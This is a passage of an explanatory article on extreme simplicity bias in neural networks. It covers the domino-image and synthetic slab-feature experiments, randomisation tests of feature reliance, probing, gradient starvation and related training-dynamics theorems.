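# Extreme simplicity bias: when neural networks ignore equally predictive complex features

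## What does it mean for a network to ignore a feature?

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to compute simple functions of their input when more complex ones would fit the training examples equally well. The bias is extreme when several features of the data are each enough to predict the right answer, but the network ignores all except the simplest, meaning that changes to the others do not affect its output. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They trained networks on domino images, which stack a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks' predictions depended only on the digit.

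A feature here is a property or block of the input that predicts the label. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling photographs of white swans from photographs of bears. One feature is colour, which is easy to compute and right on most pictures but fails on polar bears. Another is shape, which is harder to compute but nearly always right.

### A dataset with two ways to be right

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. With two labels, +1 and −1, a network usually computes a single score for each input, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. Training starts from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure, takes a small batch of labelled examples, computes a loss (a number that is large when the scores disagree with the labels), adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats many thousands of times. The loss depends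 only on the scores and labels, so a network that gets every label right from colour can reach as low a loss as one that does so from shape.

Four invented data points are enough to show the problem. Each has two coordinates, and either coordinate alone gives the label.

| Point | Label | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B | +1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −0.9 | 0 |

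The coordinate x₁ is a linear feature because one threshold, at zero, separates the classes. x₂ is nonlinear because the positive points lie at both ends and the negative points in the middle, so separating them takes two thresholds, at −0.5 and 0.5. Shah and colleagues call a coordinate like x₂ a k-slab, where k is the number of alternating intervals and k−1 is the number of thresholds needed, so x₂ is a 3-slab. They rank features by the number of thresholds, which is one of several competing definitions of simplicity.

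The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer changes. A classifier that uses only x₁ has the vertical line x₁ = 0 as its boundary, and one that uses only x₂ has two horizontal lines. Both classify all four points correctly, but their margins differ. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest data point, or how far that point must move before its classification changes. The vertical line passes 0.4 from point B. A bent boundary that uses both coordinates and runs midway between the classes stays at least 0.67 from every point. A learner that maximized the margin would therefore use both features, and since large networks can easily express the bent boundary, one might expect training to find it.

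### The randomisation test

All of these classifiers score 100% on ordinary data, so accuracy on that data cannot show which one a network has learned. To find out, Shah and colleagues break the link between the features. Let S be a coordinate or a set of coordinates, and let Sᶜ be all the others. They draw an example with its label, draw a second example independently, and replace the S part of the first with the S part of the second, leaving the first example's Sᶜ part and label unchanged. The classifier's accuracy on examples built this way is its S-randomised accuracy. On a finite test set, this amounts to shuffling the S values across examples. Every value of S still occurs as often as before, but S no longer carries any information about the label.

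They also report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones and so does not depend on the threshold between the labels. They use the area under the precision–recall curve. A version that can be counted by hand is the share of pairs, one positive and one negative example, in which the positive example has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Both versions give 1.0 for a perfect ranking and, on a large test set with equal classes, about 0.5 for a random one. This section uses the hand-counted version.

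We compare three models. The first model's score is x₁. The second scores +0.6 when x₂ is at either end and −0.6 when it is in the middle. The third adds those two scores. To shuffle a column, we give each point the value of the next point down and give D the value of A. Shuffling x₁ gives 0.4, −0.5, −0.9, 0.8, and shuffling x₂ gives −1, 0, 0, 1.

| Model uses | Original data: accuracy / AUC | x₁ shuffled: accuracy / AUC | x₂ shuffled: accuracy / AUC |
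|---|---|---|---|
| only x₁ | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| only x₂ | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| both | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 1.0 |

With so few points, the exact figures depend on the shuffle. For the model that uses only x₁, accuracy and AUC after shuffling x₁ average 0.5 over all twenty-four orderings, and with thousands of test points a random shuffle will give values close to 0.5. The top row shows the pattern expected under extreme simplicity bias, where performance falls to chance when the simple feature is shuffled and does not change when the complex one is.

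Accuracy and AUC can still stay the same when a network depends weakly on a feature. Suppose the combined model gave x₂ a weight of 1 instead of 0.6. Shuffling x₁ would then not change any predicted label or rank any negative point above a positive one, so both measures would stay at 1.0, even though the score of point D would rise from −1.9 to −0.2. Shah and colleagues therefore compare the scores themselves. They call a network invariant to a set of features only if shuffling that set leaves the distribution of scores essentially unchanged. They also shuffle all the complex features together. This matters because if a network used two redundant complex features, shuffling one at a time might have little effect and make both look unused.

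A harsher variant swaps values instead of shuffling them. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, replaced the digit in every domino image with one from the opposite class and kept the label. This swap raises the error of a network that depends only on the digit to nearly 100%, compared with 50% under a shuffle, where half the digits still match the label by chance.

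### Reliance, decodability and learnability

The randomisation test measures reliance, the degree to which the output changes when a feature changes. "The network ignores the photograph" can also suggest that the network contains no information about the photograph, or that it could never have learned to classify by it. Neither claim follows from zero reliance, and each needs a separate experiment.

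To test whether a feature is present inside a network, researchers freeze the weights, record the activations (the outputs of the internal units) at some layer, and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from those activations. The probe's accuracy is the feature's decodability. Decodability can be high even when the feature plays no part in the output or the network is untrained. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) tested an image network with random weights on large letters made of small copies of another letter. A linear probe on one of the upper layers could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing. Some of what a probe finds after training may therefore have been there from the start, so the untrained network is the right baseline. When two features predicted the label equally well, one was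 much more decodable than the other after training. The weaker feature sometimes fell below its untrained level but rarely vanished.

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a network that barely relied on a feature that could be decoded from it with high accuracy. The images had a digit on top and a coat or a dress below, and in training each digit always appeared with the same type of garment. On test images that did not follow this pairing, the network got 0% right for the combination of digit and garment on which it did worst. Yet a probe on its last convolutional layer could tell coats from dresses with high accuracy.

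Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to the same gap in earlier neuroscience. In work on human vision, an object's category could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised it. The paper recommends removing or altering the information and checking whether anything downstream changes. The randomisation test does this at the input.

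If digit and garment always agree in the data used to fit a probe, a probe meant to detect the garment may detect the digit instead. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this by fitting their probes on data in which every combination was equally common. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, calls a feature weakly decodable if a probe works on data like the training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without refitting, still works after someone alters the relevant part of the input. Even if a feature is strongly decodable, the model may not use it. A probe's accuracy may also partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. Yunis could read car versus truck with 65% accuracy from networks whose predictions still followed the digit, but warned that the figure was probably too high because the probe was nearly as large as the network.

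Testing whether a network can learn the complex feature requires a different experiment, in which researchers remove the simple feature from the data and train a new network. If the new network succeeds, neither the architecture nor the number of examples was the obstacle. Shah and colleagues ran this check on their synthetic data, and networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples. The check is needed because gradient-based training is known to fail on slab-like features when the number of slabs is large, and a network that ignored such a feature would not be showing a preference for the simpler one. Shah and colleagues mainly used features with five and seven slabs, which SGD learns quickly.

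These distinctions matter because each case has a different remedy. If a feature is decodable but unused, refitting the network's last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, may be enough. If training has removed the feature from the activations, the network needs to be trained differently. If the feature was never learnable, the remedy is more data or a different architecture.

### From explanation to possible defect

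For several years researchers discussed simplicity bias mostly as good news, because it seemed to explain why large networks generalise. These networks typically have more weights than training examples, and according to classical learning theory, such flexible models should fit the noise in their training data and do badly on new data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that SGD could fit networks perfectly to images with random labels, without any change to the training settings. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, such a network has 90% error on new images, the same as guessing. Since a network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data, something must steer training on real labels towards solutions that generalise.

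A preference for simple solutions was an attractive explanation for why networks generalise. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found that the architecture favours simple functions even before training. They drew the weights of a small network at random many millions of times and counted how often each function appeared. The network's seven binary inputs allow 2¹²⁸ different functions, and the ones that appeared often were all highly compressible. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found that early in training, a linear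 classifier accounted for almost all of a network's success. The network kept these early gains as it went on to fit harder examples.

Simple solutions generalise if the target function is simple too, a condition that proponents of this explanation acknowledged. Valle Pérez and colleagues reported that their network did badly when the target function was complex. Classical theory has theorems that tie the simplicity of a whole class of models to good generalisation. The newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of an individual model, and in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) say they know of no comparable theorem for that. They argue that these appeals to "simplicity" rest on an unstated, substantive assumption about the data.

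In this literature, "generalise" nearly always means doing well on new examples from the same source as the training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that any cue perfectly correlated with the label is good enough for that purpose. In the four-point dataset, a network that uses only x₁ generalises perfectly as long as x₁ tracks the label.

Shah and colleagues objected that the favourable studies had looked only at settings where all the predictive features were simple, so a preference for simple features could do no visible harm. When they paired a simple feature with a complex one, they found that the network learned a smaller margin than it could have. They also found that if the simple feature is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used, the network fails there even if the complex feature remains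 reliable, because it has not learned to use that feature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of the data and model scales at which networks learn parity features (whether a set of bits holds an odd or even number of ones), credits Shah and colleagues with being the first to focus on the harms of simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues ran their experiments on synthetic data and stacked images, and conjectured that simplicity bias also explains why networks trained on real data are brittle.

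## What happened when networks were offered a simple and a complex feature?

In every pairing that Shah and colleagues tried with standard training from random weights, the networks used only the simple feature. They tested this on synthetic data, which let them set each feature's complexity exactly, and on domino images, which let them use real pictures and well-known image networks. They also proved a version of the result for a small network with one hidden layer.

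### Synthetic data with features of known complexity

Each synthetic example is a list of 50 numbers, or coordinates, any one of which is enough to determine the label. Each coordinate is a linear, 5-slab or 7-slab feature. Under the paper's default settings, the two classes occupy the following intervals.

| Feature | Negative examples | Positive examples | Thresholds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 to −0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
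| 5-slab | −1 to −0.76; −0.12 to 0.12; 0.76 to 1 | −0.56 to −0.32; 0.32 to 0.56 | 4 |
| 7-slab | −0.69 to −0.57; −0.06 to 0.06; 0.57 to 0.69 | −1 to −0.89; −0.37 to −0.26; 0.26 to 0.37; 0.89 to 1 | 6 |

Neighbouring intervals are 0.2 apart in all three types, so a classifier with its thresholds midway between them has a margin of 0.1 whichever feature it uses. Besides needing fewer thresholds, the linear feature has the advantage that its points lie farther from the nearest threshold, at an average distance of 0.55 compared with about 0.17 for a 5-slab feature.

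The mean and variance of a slab feature don't distinguish the two classes. Both classes average zero because the intervals are symmetric, and Shah and colleagues set the share of examples in the outermost intervals so that both classes also have the same variance. A network therefore has to find where the intervals begin and end. A single threshold on a 5-slab feature can classify at most about 69% of examples correctly.

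The two main datasets combine these features. LMS-5 ("linear and multiple 5-slabs") has one linear feature and 49 features of the 5-slab type. MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab feature and 49 of the 7-slab type. The 5-slab type is the complex option in LMS-5 but the simple one in MS-(5,7). A bias towards linear features alone would not lead networks to use the 5-slab feature over the 7-slab ones in MS-(5,7).

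Before training, Shah and colleagues multiplied every example by the same random rotation matrix. Each of the network's 50 inputs was then a mixture of all 50 features, so no single input carried the simple feature, and the network had to find the right direction in the 50-dimensional space. Rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so the margins stayed the same. To run the randomisation test, they undid the rotation, shuffled the features they wanted to test, and rotated the data again.

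### What shuffling did to the scores

The researchers trained three kinds of network on each dataset, using one-layer and two-layer versions of each. In a fully connected network, every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. A convolutional network slides small filters over groups of neighbouring inputs. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a type of recurrent network, processes the input piece by piece and carries a summary forward.

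All twelve networks gave the same result. After the researchers shuffled the simple feature, AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51 on LMS-5 and 0.50 on MS-(5,7). After they shuffled all 49 complex features instead, it was 1.00 in every case. (The caption of one figure in the paper has the two shuffles the wrong way round, but the main text and the tables agree on this reading.)

In the second shuffle, the researchers replace the values of all 49 complex features in each example with those from one other example. About half the time, that other example has the opposite label, so all 49 complex features indicate one class while the simple feature indicates the other. The networks still ranked every positive example above every negative one.

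The drop to an AUC of 0.5 shows that the networks needed the simple feature, and it also limits how much they can have used the complex ones. When the simple feature's values are shuffled, they put a pair of one positive and one negative test example in the right order a quarter of the time and in the wrong order a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, both values come from the same class. A network that used the complex features to order those remaining pairs could rank up to 75% of all pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. Since the AUC was 0.5, the networks can have used the complex features very little, even for those pairs.

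Whether the networks used a 5-slab feature depended on whether the data also contained a simpler one. On MS-(5,7), where the 5-slab feature was the simpler of the two, the networks learned the four thresholds needed to classify examples by it, which shows that they could learn nonlinear features. On LMS-5, where a linear feature was also available, the 5-slab feature had no effect on the output.

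Shah and colleagues also plotted the decision boundaries of fully connected networks. Each plot showed the simple feature against the complex feature that most influenced the network, where dependence on a complex feature was most likely to appear. The boundaries still depended only on the simple feature.

They write that "arbitrarily perturbing" the complex features has no effect on the predictions. The test supports a slightly narrower claim, because shuffling only substitutes values that already occur in the data. It does not show how the networks would respond to values far outside the training intervals.

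### The domino images

To make the domino images, Shah and colleagues paired the digit 0 with a photograph of a car and the digit 1 with a photograph of a truck. MNIST digits are greyscale and smaller than the 32 × 32 pixel photographs, so the researchers added a black border to match the size and copied the digits into all three colour channels. They then placed each digit above a photograph to make an image 64 pixels high and 32 wide.

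The paper reports 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. These are the sizes of the full CIFAR-10 training and test sets, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 training photographs of cars and trucks. The networks were therefore trained on at most 10,000 different photographs, even if the training set contained 50,000 images.

The digit is meant to represent the linear feature, and the photograph the slabs. The digit is probably easier to classify. A handwritten zero usually has an empty centre and a one has a filled centre, so a few pixels nearly determine the class, while cars and trucks appear in many colours, from many angles and against many backgrounds. But nobody counted the thresholds each half needs, which can be done for the synthetic features. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where Shah and colleagues presented the work, called the assumption that MNIST is less complex than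 CIFAR-10 intuitive but not otherwise justified.

The researchers trained four convolutional image networks: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They differ in size and in how their layers connect. The versions commonly used for CIFAR-10 range from about 2 million weights for MobileNetV2 to about 24 million for ResNet50. All four reached about 100% accuracy on the domino images.

Shah and colleagues built two more datasets with different classes to check that the result did not depend on their choice of pictures. The table shows each network's AUC after the researchers shuffled the digits.

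| Network | 0 + car vs 1 + truck | 1 + car vs 4 + truck | 0 + plane vs 1 + ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

When the researchers shuffled the photographs instead, AUC was 1.00 for every network on every dataset. Changing the digits from 0 and 1 to 1 and 4 matters because 1 and 4 both have strokes near the centre, so the test does not depend on one especially easy pair. Replacing cars and trucks with planes and ships, as shown in the last column, also made no real difference to the result.

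Several values in the table are slightly above 0.5. If we treat the largest, 0.54, as a share of correctly ordered pairs, the network would have ordered pairs with the same class of digit correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This could reflect a very weak dependence on the photograph or chance variation in a particular shuffle. Either way, 0.54 is far below the 0.75 that a network could reach by using the photograph to order all such pairs.

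### Could the networks have used the complex features?

When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the synthetic data, networks used the complex features to classify without error, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

In the corresponding check on the domino images, GoogLeNet trained only on the photographs told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. The photograph was learnable, but in practice slightly less reliable than the digit. This difference could explain why the networks used the digit, but not why they made no use of a second feature that was right 95% of the time. The synthetic data had no such difference, because networks could reach 100% accuracy with either feature.

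Shah and colleagues also tested whether many complex features could together outweigh one simple feature, since each slab feature might have a weak effect on the weights during training. They increased the number of complex features to 249 and used a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, which had ample capacity to combine them. AUC still fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the simple feature, and stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all 249 complex ones.

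The researchers also tested smaller inputs of two, five or ten coordinates, with one linear feature and between one and six 7-slab features. The two-coordinate inputs had only one feature of each kind. AUC after shuffling the linear feature was 0.50 or 0.51 in every case, and shuffling the slab features again had no effect. The result therefore does not depend on hiding the complex features among many others. Changing the optimiser or adding common forms of regularisation did not alter it either.

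These controls make it hard to attribute the result to the data or the networks' capacity. One of the NeurIPS reviewers wrote that they were surprised less by the existence of such pitfalls of simplicity bias than by how strong they are.

### Confidence when the features disagree

As the four-point example showed, AUC can stay at 1.00 while the scores change, so the photograph could still affect the network's confidence.

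An image classifier with two classes can produce a raw score z, called a logit, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the positive class. Suppose the digit 1 adds 4 to the logit and a truck adds 2, while a 0 subtracts 4 and a car subtracts 2. An image of a 1 above a truck then has a logit of 6 and a probability of 99.8%. Replacing the truck with a car lowers the logit to 2 and the probability to 88%. The network still predicts the same class but is less confident, as it should be when half of the image is evidence for the other class.

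Shah and colleagues looked for a drop of this kind by comparing the logits of positive examples before and after each shuffle. Shuffling the photographs left the distribution of logits almost unchanged. About half of the shuffled images had a photograph from the wrong class, so any substantial contribution from the photograph would have pulled many of the logits towards zero. The logits also barely changed when they shuffled all the complex features for fully connected networks on LMS-5 and MS-(5,7), so all these networks were about as confident when the other features contradicted the simple one as when they agreed with it.

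Shuffling the digits, by contrast, turned the logits of positive examples into a random mixture of the values that positive and negative examples had before. When a 0 appeared above a truck, the network gave the image the kind of score it normally gave to a 0 above a car, so it confidently misclassified the truck.

Some common methods for detecting unusual inputs look for low confidence or abnormal logits, assuming that a network's output will change when its input no longer resembles the training data. A 0 above a truck never occurs in the training data, yet the network's output for it looks normal. Shah and colleagues point out that such detectors may fail for this reason.

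The evidence on logits is less precise than the evidence on AUC. The researchers compared plotted distributions and described them as "essentially identical", without giving a number for the difference. They also compared whole distributions, not each image's logit before and after the change. Small shifts in a few images could go unnoticed, but a shift large enough to be a useful warning should have been visible.

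### Limits of the design

All of these experiments have two classes, so once a network can tell the two digits apart, the photograph cannot improve its accuracy. With ten digits and ten types of object, the network would have to separate many more pairs of classes. Some digits are much easier to confuse than others, and the photograph might help with the hard cases. Shah and colleagues did not test this.

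The features also agree perfectly throughout training. No training image shows a 0 above a truck, so nothing in the data indicates whether the label refers to the digit or to the vehicle. Several rules fit the training data, including labeling images by their digit, and the experiments show which one standard training arrives at. If the features conflicted in even a modest number of training images, a network that used only the digit would make mistakes during training. But Shah and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which the simple feature was less reliable than the complex ones, and the networks still relied on it alone.

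Shah and colleagues trained their networks without data augmentation, the common practice of training image networks on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of each picture. Augmentation could affect the two halves of a domino differently. For instance, cropping might cut off part of a digit and make it less reliable. The researchers stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01 or after 500 passes through the data, so the results do not cover much longer training.

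The networks in the main experiments also started from random weights. In practice, many image classifiers start from a network that was already trained on a large collection of photographs and can respond to shapes and objects. For such a network, the photograph might not be the harder half. Shah and colleagues tried something similar on synthetic data. They started with networks that already classified examples by 7-slab features, then added a linear feature to the data. These networks came to use the linear feature, but some still relied partly on the slabs.

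Finally, each feature had its own coordinates or its own half of the image, always in the same place. This made the randomisation test clean, because the researchers could swap one photograph for another without changing any pixel of the digit. In a photograph of a swan, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so it is harder to shuffle one without changing the other.

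## Why does training settle on the simple feature?

Early in training, a weight grows quickly if the feature it multiplies agrees with the label on average. This is true of a linear feature but not a slab feature, so the network first fits the labels with the linear feature. The loss is then small, so little gradient remains for learning anything else. Shah and colleagues proved the first half of this account for a small network, and later theorems cover broader classes of data. It is less clear whether the network would still ignore the complex feature if training ran much longer.

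### The first gradient steps

For their proof, Shah and colleagues use a simplified dataset called LSN (linear, 3-slab and noise). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a separate coin flip sets ε to +1 or −1. The two informative coordinates are

x₁ = y and x₂ = ((y + 1)/2)·ε.

The other d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise, unrelated to the label. x₂ is +1 or −1 on positive examples, where (y + 1)/2 equals 1, and 0 on negative examples.

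| Case | Probability | x₁ | x₂ | y·x₁ | y·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = +1, ε = +1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y = +1, ε = −1 | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| y = −1 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the score were w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first gradient step would change w₁ in proportion to the average of y·x₁, which is 1, and w₂ in proportion to the average of y·x₂, which is 0. The positive examples at the two ends of the slab pull w₂ in opposite directions, so their effects cancel. The average is also 0 for the 5-slab and 7-slab features, because both classes have the same mean.

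A purely linear score could never use x₂, so the real question concerns a network with hidden units. The one in the proof computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x),

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. There are k hidden units. Each output weight vⱼ stays fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the input weights wⱼ. A unit learns only from examples on which it is active, meaning that wⱼ·x is positive.

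If a unit's weight on x₂ starts above zero, the unit is active slightly more often at x₂ = +1 than at x₂ = −1, so the two pulls on w₂ don't quite cancel. The imbalance is tiny when there are many coordinates. With d = 10,000 and typical starting weights, the average that drives w₁ is 0.5, since the unit is active on about half the examples, while the average that drives w₂ is about 0.002. Once w₁ has grown, it almost alone determines whether the unit is active. The unit then responds to both kinds of positive example or to neither, and the pulls on w₂ cancel again.

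### Theorem 1

The theorem turns this argument into a statement about the trained network. Its main conditions are:

- The network has one hidden layer, and its input weights start as Gaussian values with variance 1/(dk log⁴ d).
- The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which gives no gradient once y·f(x) exceeds 1.
- The number of training examples is at least of order d², and d is large compared with √k log k.
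- Training consists of a constant number of mini-batch gradient steps.

With probability close to 1, the test error is then at most 1/poly(d), meaning that it shrinks at least as fast as a power of d, and the weights of every hidden unit j satisfy

- linear coordinate: |w₁ⱼ| = (2/√k)(1 − c/√log d) + O(1/(√(dk) log d))
- slab coordinate: |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) log d))
- all noise coordinates together: ‖w₃:d,ⱼ‖ = O(1/(√k log d))

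where c is a constant. The weight on the linear coordinate ends up larger than the weight on the slab by a factor of roughly √d. The network classifies almost perfectly and makes practically no use of x₂.

The proof is an induction over gradient steps of size η. If the slab and noise weights are still small after t steps, then y·f(x) is close to tη/4 on every example, which is below 1 as long as t is less than 4/η. The hinge loss is then active on every example, so all examples count equally in the gradient, and Shah and colleagues can write the gradients in closed form. Each step moves w₁ⱼ by about ηvⱼ/2, while the slab and noise weights change so little that they are still small at step t + 1. After nearly 4/η steps, w₁ⱼ is close to 2vⱼ, or ±2/√k, and y·f(x) is close to 1. Every step uses a fresh batch of examples, which keeps the data independent of the current weights.

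The theorem describes the network just before the hinge loss vanishes. After that, examples whose scores have passed 1 contribute no gradient, so little gradient remains to change the slab weight.

The theorem applies to very large d. With a step size of 1, the constants in the proof require d to exceed e¹²⁰⁰⁰, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the experiments with 50 coordinates. LSN also favours the linear feature because its classes are 2 apart on x₁ and only 1 apart on x₂, but Shah and colleagues state that the result holds even when the linear feature has a much smaller margin than the slab. This may be because the average of y·x₁ stays above 0 even when the margin is small. With x₁ = 0.1y, for example, it would be 0.1.

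### Gradient starvation

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy loss, which never reaches exactly zero. For two classes, the loss on an example is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = y·f(x) is the score in the correct direction. The example's gradient with respect to the weights includes a factor of 1/(1 + eᶻ), which shrinks as z grows.

| z | Loss | Factor on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
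| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

If the digit in a domino image raises the score z to 4.6 on every example, the photograph gets about one fiftieth of the gradient it would have had at the start. This holds however informative the photograph is, because the factor that scales the gradient depends only on z.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for when frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength, using the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could fit the book by learning chess or by reading the arrows. Once it reads the arrows, the positions themselves produce almost no gradient.

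In another experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained on two interlocking groups of points in the plane. When no straight line separated the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the points were shifted slightly so that a line could separate them with a small margin, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training did not bring back the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, the Adam optimiser or a different architecture.

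Their theorem concerns a linearised network, whose output is a linear function of its weights. In such a network, a "feature" is a direction in the space of gradients, with a strength s that measures how prominent it is in the data. The network's response z* to a feature is how strongly its trained output uses that direction. For two features that share some examples, with s₁ greater than s₂, Pezeshki and colleagues prove that

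dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

Making the stronger feature stronger thus reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. This result describes the optimum of a loss with weight decay, so stopping early cannot explain it. But the inequality only requires a smaller response, so it could also hold for a network that uses both features to predict the label. The features in the theorem are also mathematical directions that need not correspond to a digit or a photograph. The theorem supports a tendency towards imbalance but doesn't establish how extreme it gets. The paper also proposes a modified loss, which penalises large scores so that the gradient doesn't fade as quickly.

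On LSN, the slab feature gets almost no gradient even at the start of training, because its contributions cancel. Starvation may then prevent the network from ever learning a feature that it would otherwise have learned eventually.

### Wider networks and broader data

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, replaced LSN with a family of datasets in which the coordinates are independent given the label. Exactly one coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, and one or more of the others separate them with a nonlinear boundary.

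They define simplicity bias as dependence on a low-dimensional subspace. They check for it with a version of the randomisation test, in which replacing everything outside the subspace with values from another input should hardly change the output. The definition also requires that a second network can classify accurately from what lies outside the subspace.

The theorems cover two training regimes, which differ in the scale of the starting weights. In the rich regime, the weights move far from where they started and the hidden units turn towards useful directions. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move, and the network behaves like a linear model on fixed random features.

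| | Rich regime | Lazy regime |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Any dataset in the family whose linear coordinate is at least 1 from zero | One dataset with a linear coordinate at least 7 from zero and many 3-slabs |
| Result | The score depends only on the linear coordinate | The predicted label depends only on the linear coordinate |
| First-layer weights in experiments | Collapse towards a few directions | Stay spread over many directions |

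Both results assume infinitely many hidden units. The rich-regime theorem also assumes that training converges and that some technical conditions hold. Under these assumptions, only two kinds of hidden unit remain, one for each class, and neither has any weight on a nonlinear coordinate. The lazy-regime result is weaker because it allows the score to change as long as its sign does not.

Morwani and colleagues tested the prediction on domino images. They passed the images through an image network pretrained on photographs and trained only a small network with 100 hidden units on its outputs. In the rich regime, the small network reached 99.7% accuracy. When they kept the part of each input along a single direction and took everything else from another image, accuracy was still 94%, but the network's output scores changed by 39% in relative terms. The network therefore depended strongly, but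 not entirely, on that direction. The direction could also carry some information about the photograph, so this test isolates the digit less cleanly than a shuffle does. The paper also reports similar low-dimensional dependence on natural images.

In LSN and this family, a single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, do not assume this. They study two-layer networks that start from very small weights, and they divide training into three stages.

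At first the output is close to zero on every example, so every example has the same factor of 0.5 on its gradient. Each hidden unit then evolves independently of the others, at a rate set by

G(v) = ½ × the average of y·ReLU(v·x) over the training data,

where v is the direction of the unit's weights. Units turn towards the directions where G is largest in absolute value, and they grow exponentially. On the two informative coordinates of LSN, for example, G is 0.25 for a unit that reads x₁ and 0.125 for one that reads only the positive end of x₂. By the time the first unit has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown only 100-fold, even if it keeps its direction. If the starting weights are small enough, units outside the best directions become negligible.

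In the second stage, the prominent units grow to a normal size without changing direction much. The network then behaves like a much smaller one, with one unit for each of the best directions. This holds for general datasets under some technical conditions, and the number of directions does not depend on the network's width.

For the third stage, Tsoy and Konstantinov assume the data follow a specific pattern called XOR, in which the positive examples lie around two opposite points and the negative examples around two others at right angles to them. No straight line separates these classes. Hidden units gather in four directions, and as training continues without limit, everything outside those directions becomes negligible by comparison. They also assume, with support from simulations, that a network with four hidden units converges to the expected solution. In a larger simulation with 4,096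 hidden units, almost all ended up in the predicted directions.

They also trained a ResNet-18 on dominoes with ten classes, where each digit always appeared with the same type of object. To see what the network had learned about the photographs, they fitted linear probes to its last-layer activations at various points in training, using images in which digits and photographs no longer matched. The probes identified the object at most about 45% of the time, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone and 10% by guessing. Probes for the digit were right about 99% of the time.

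With light regularisation, the probe's accuracy on the photographs fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Without regularisation, its accuracy did not fall, but its weights had to be about 50 times larger. Information about the photograph was still present but had become faint relative to information about the digit. This extends the domino experiments to ten classes, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on the information the probe can decode.

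### Would longer training bring in the complex feature?

In theory, extreme simplicity bias might be temporary and disappear with longer training. Cross-entropy always leaves some gradient, so the weights keep growing, and several theorems suggest that gradient descent eventually moves towards a solution with the largest possible margin. A boundary that uses both features often has a larger margin than one that uses only the simple feature.

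The argument conflates two kinds of margin. In the earlier four-point example, the margin was a distance in input space. In the theorems, it is the smallest value of y·f(x) relative to the size of the network's weights. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have a large margin relative to its weights but a small one in input space.

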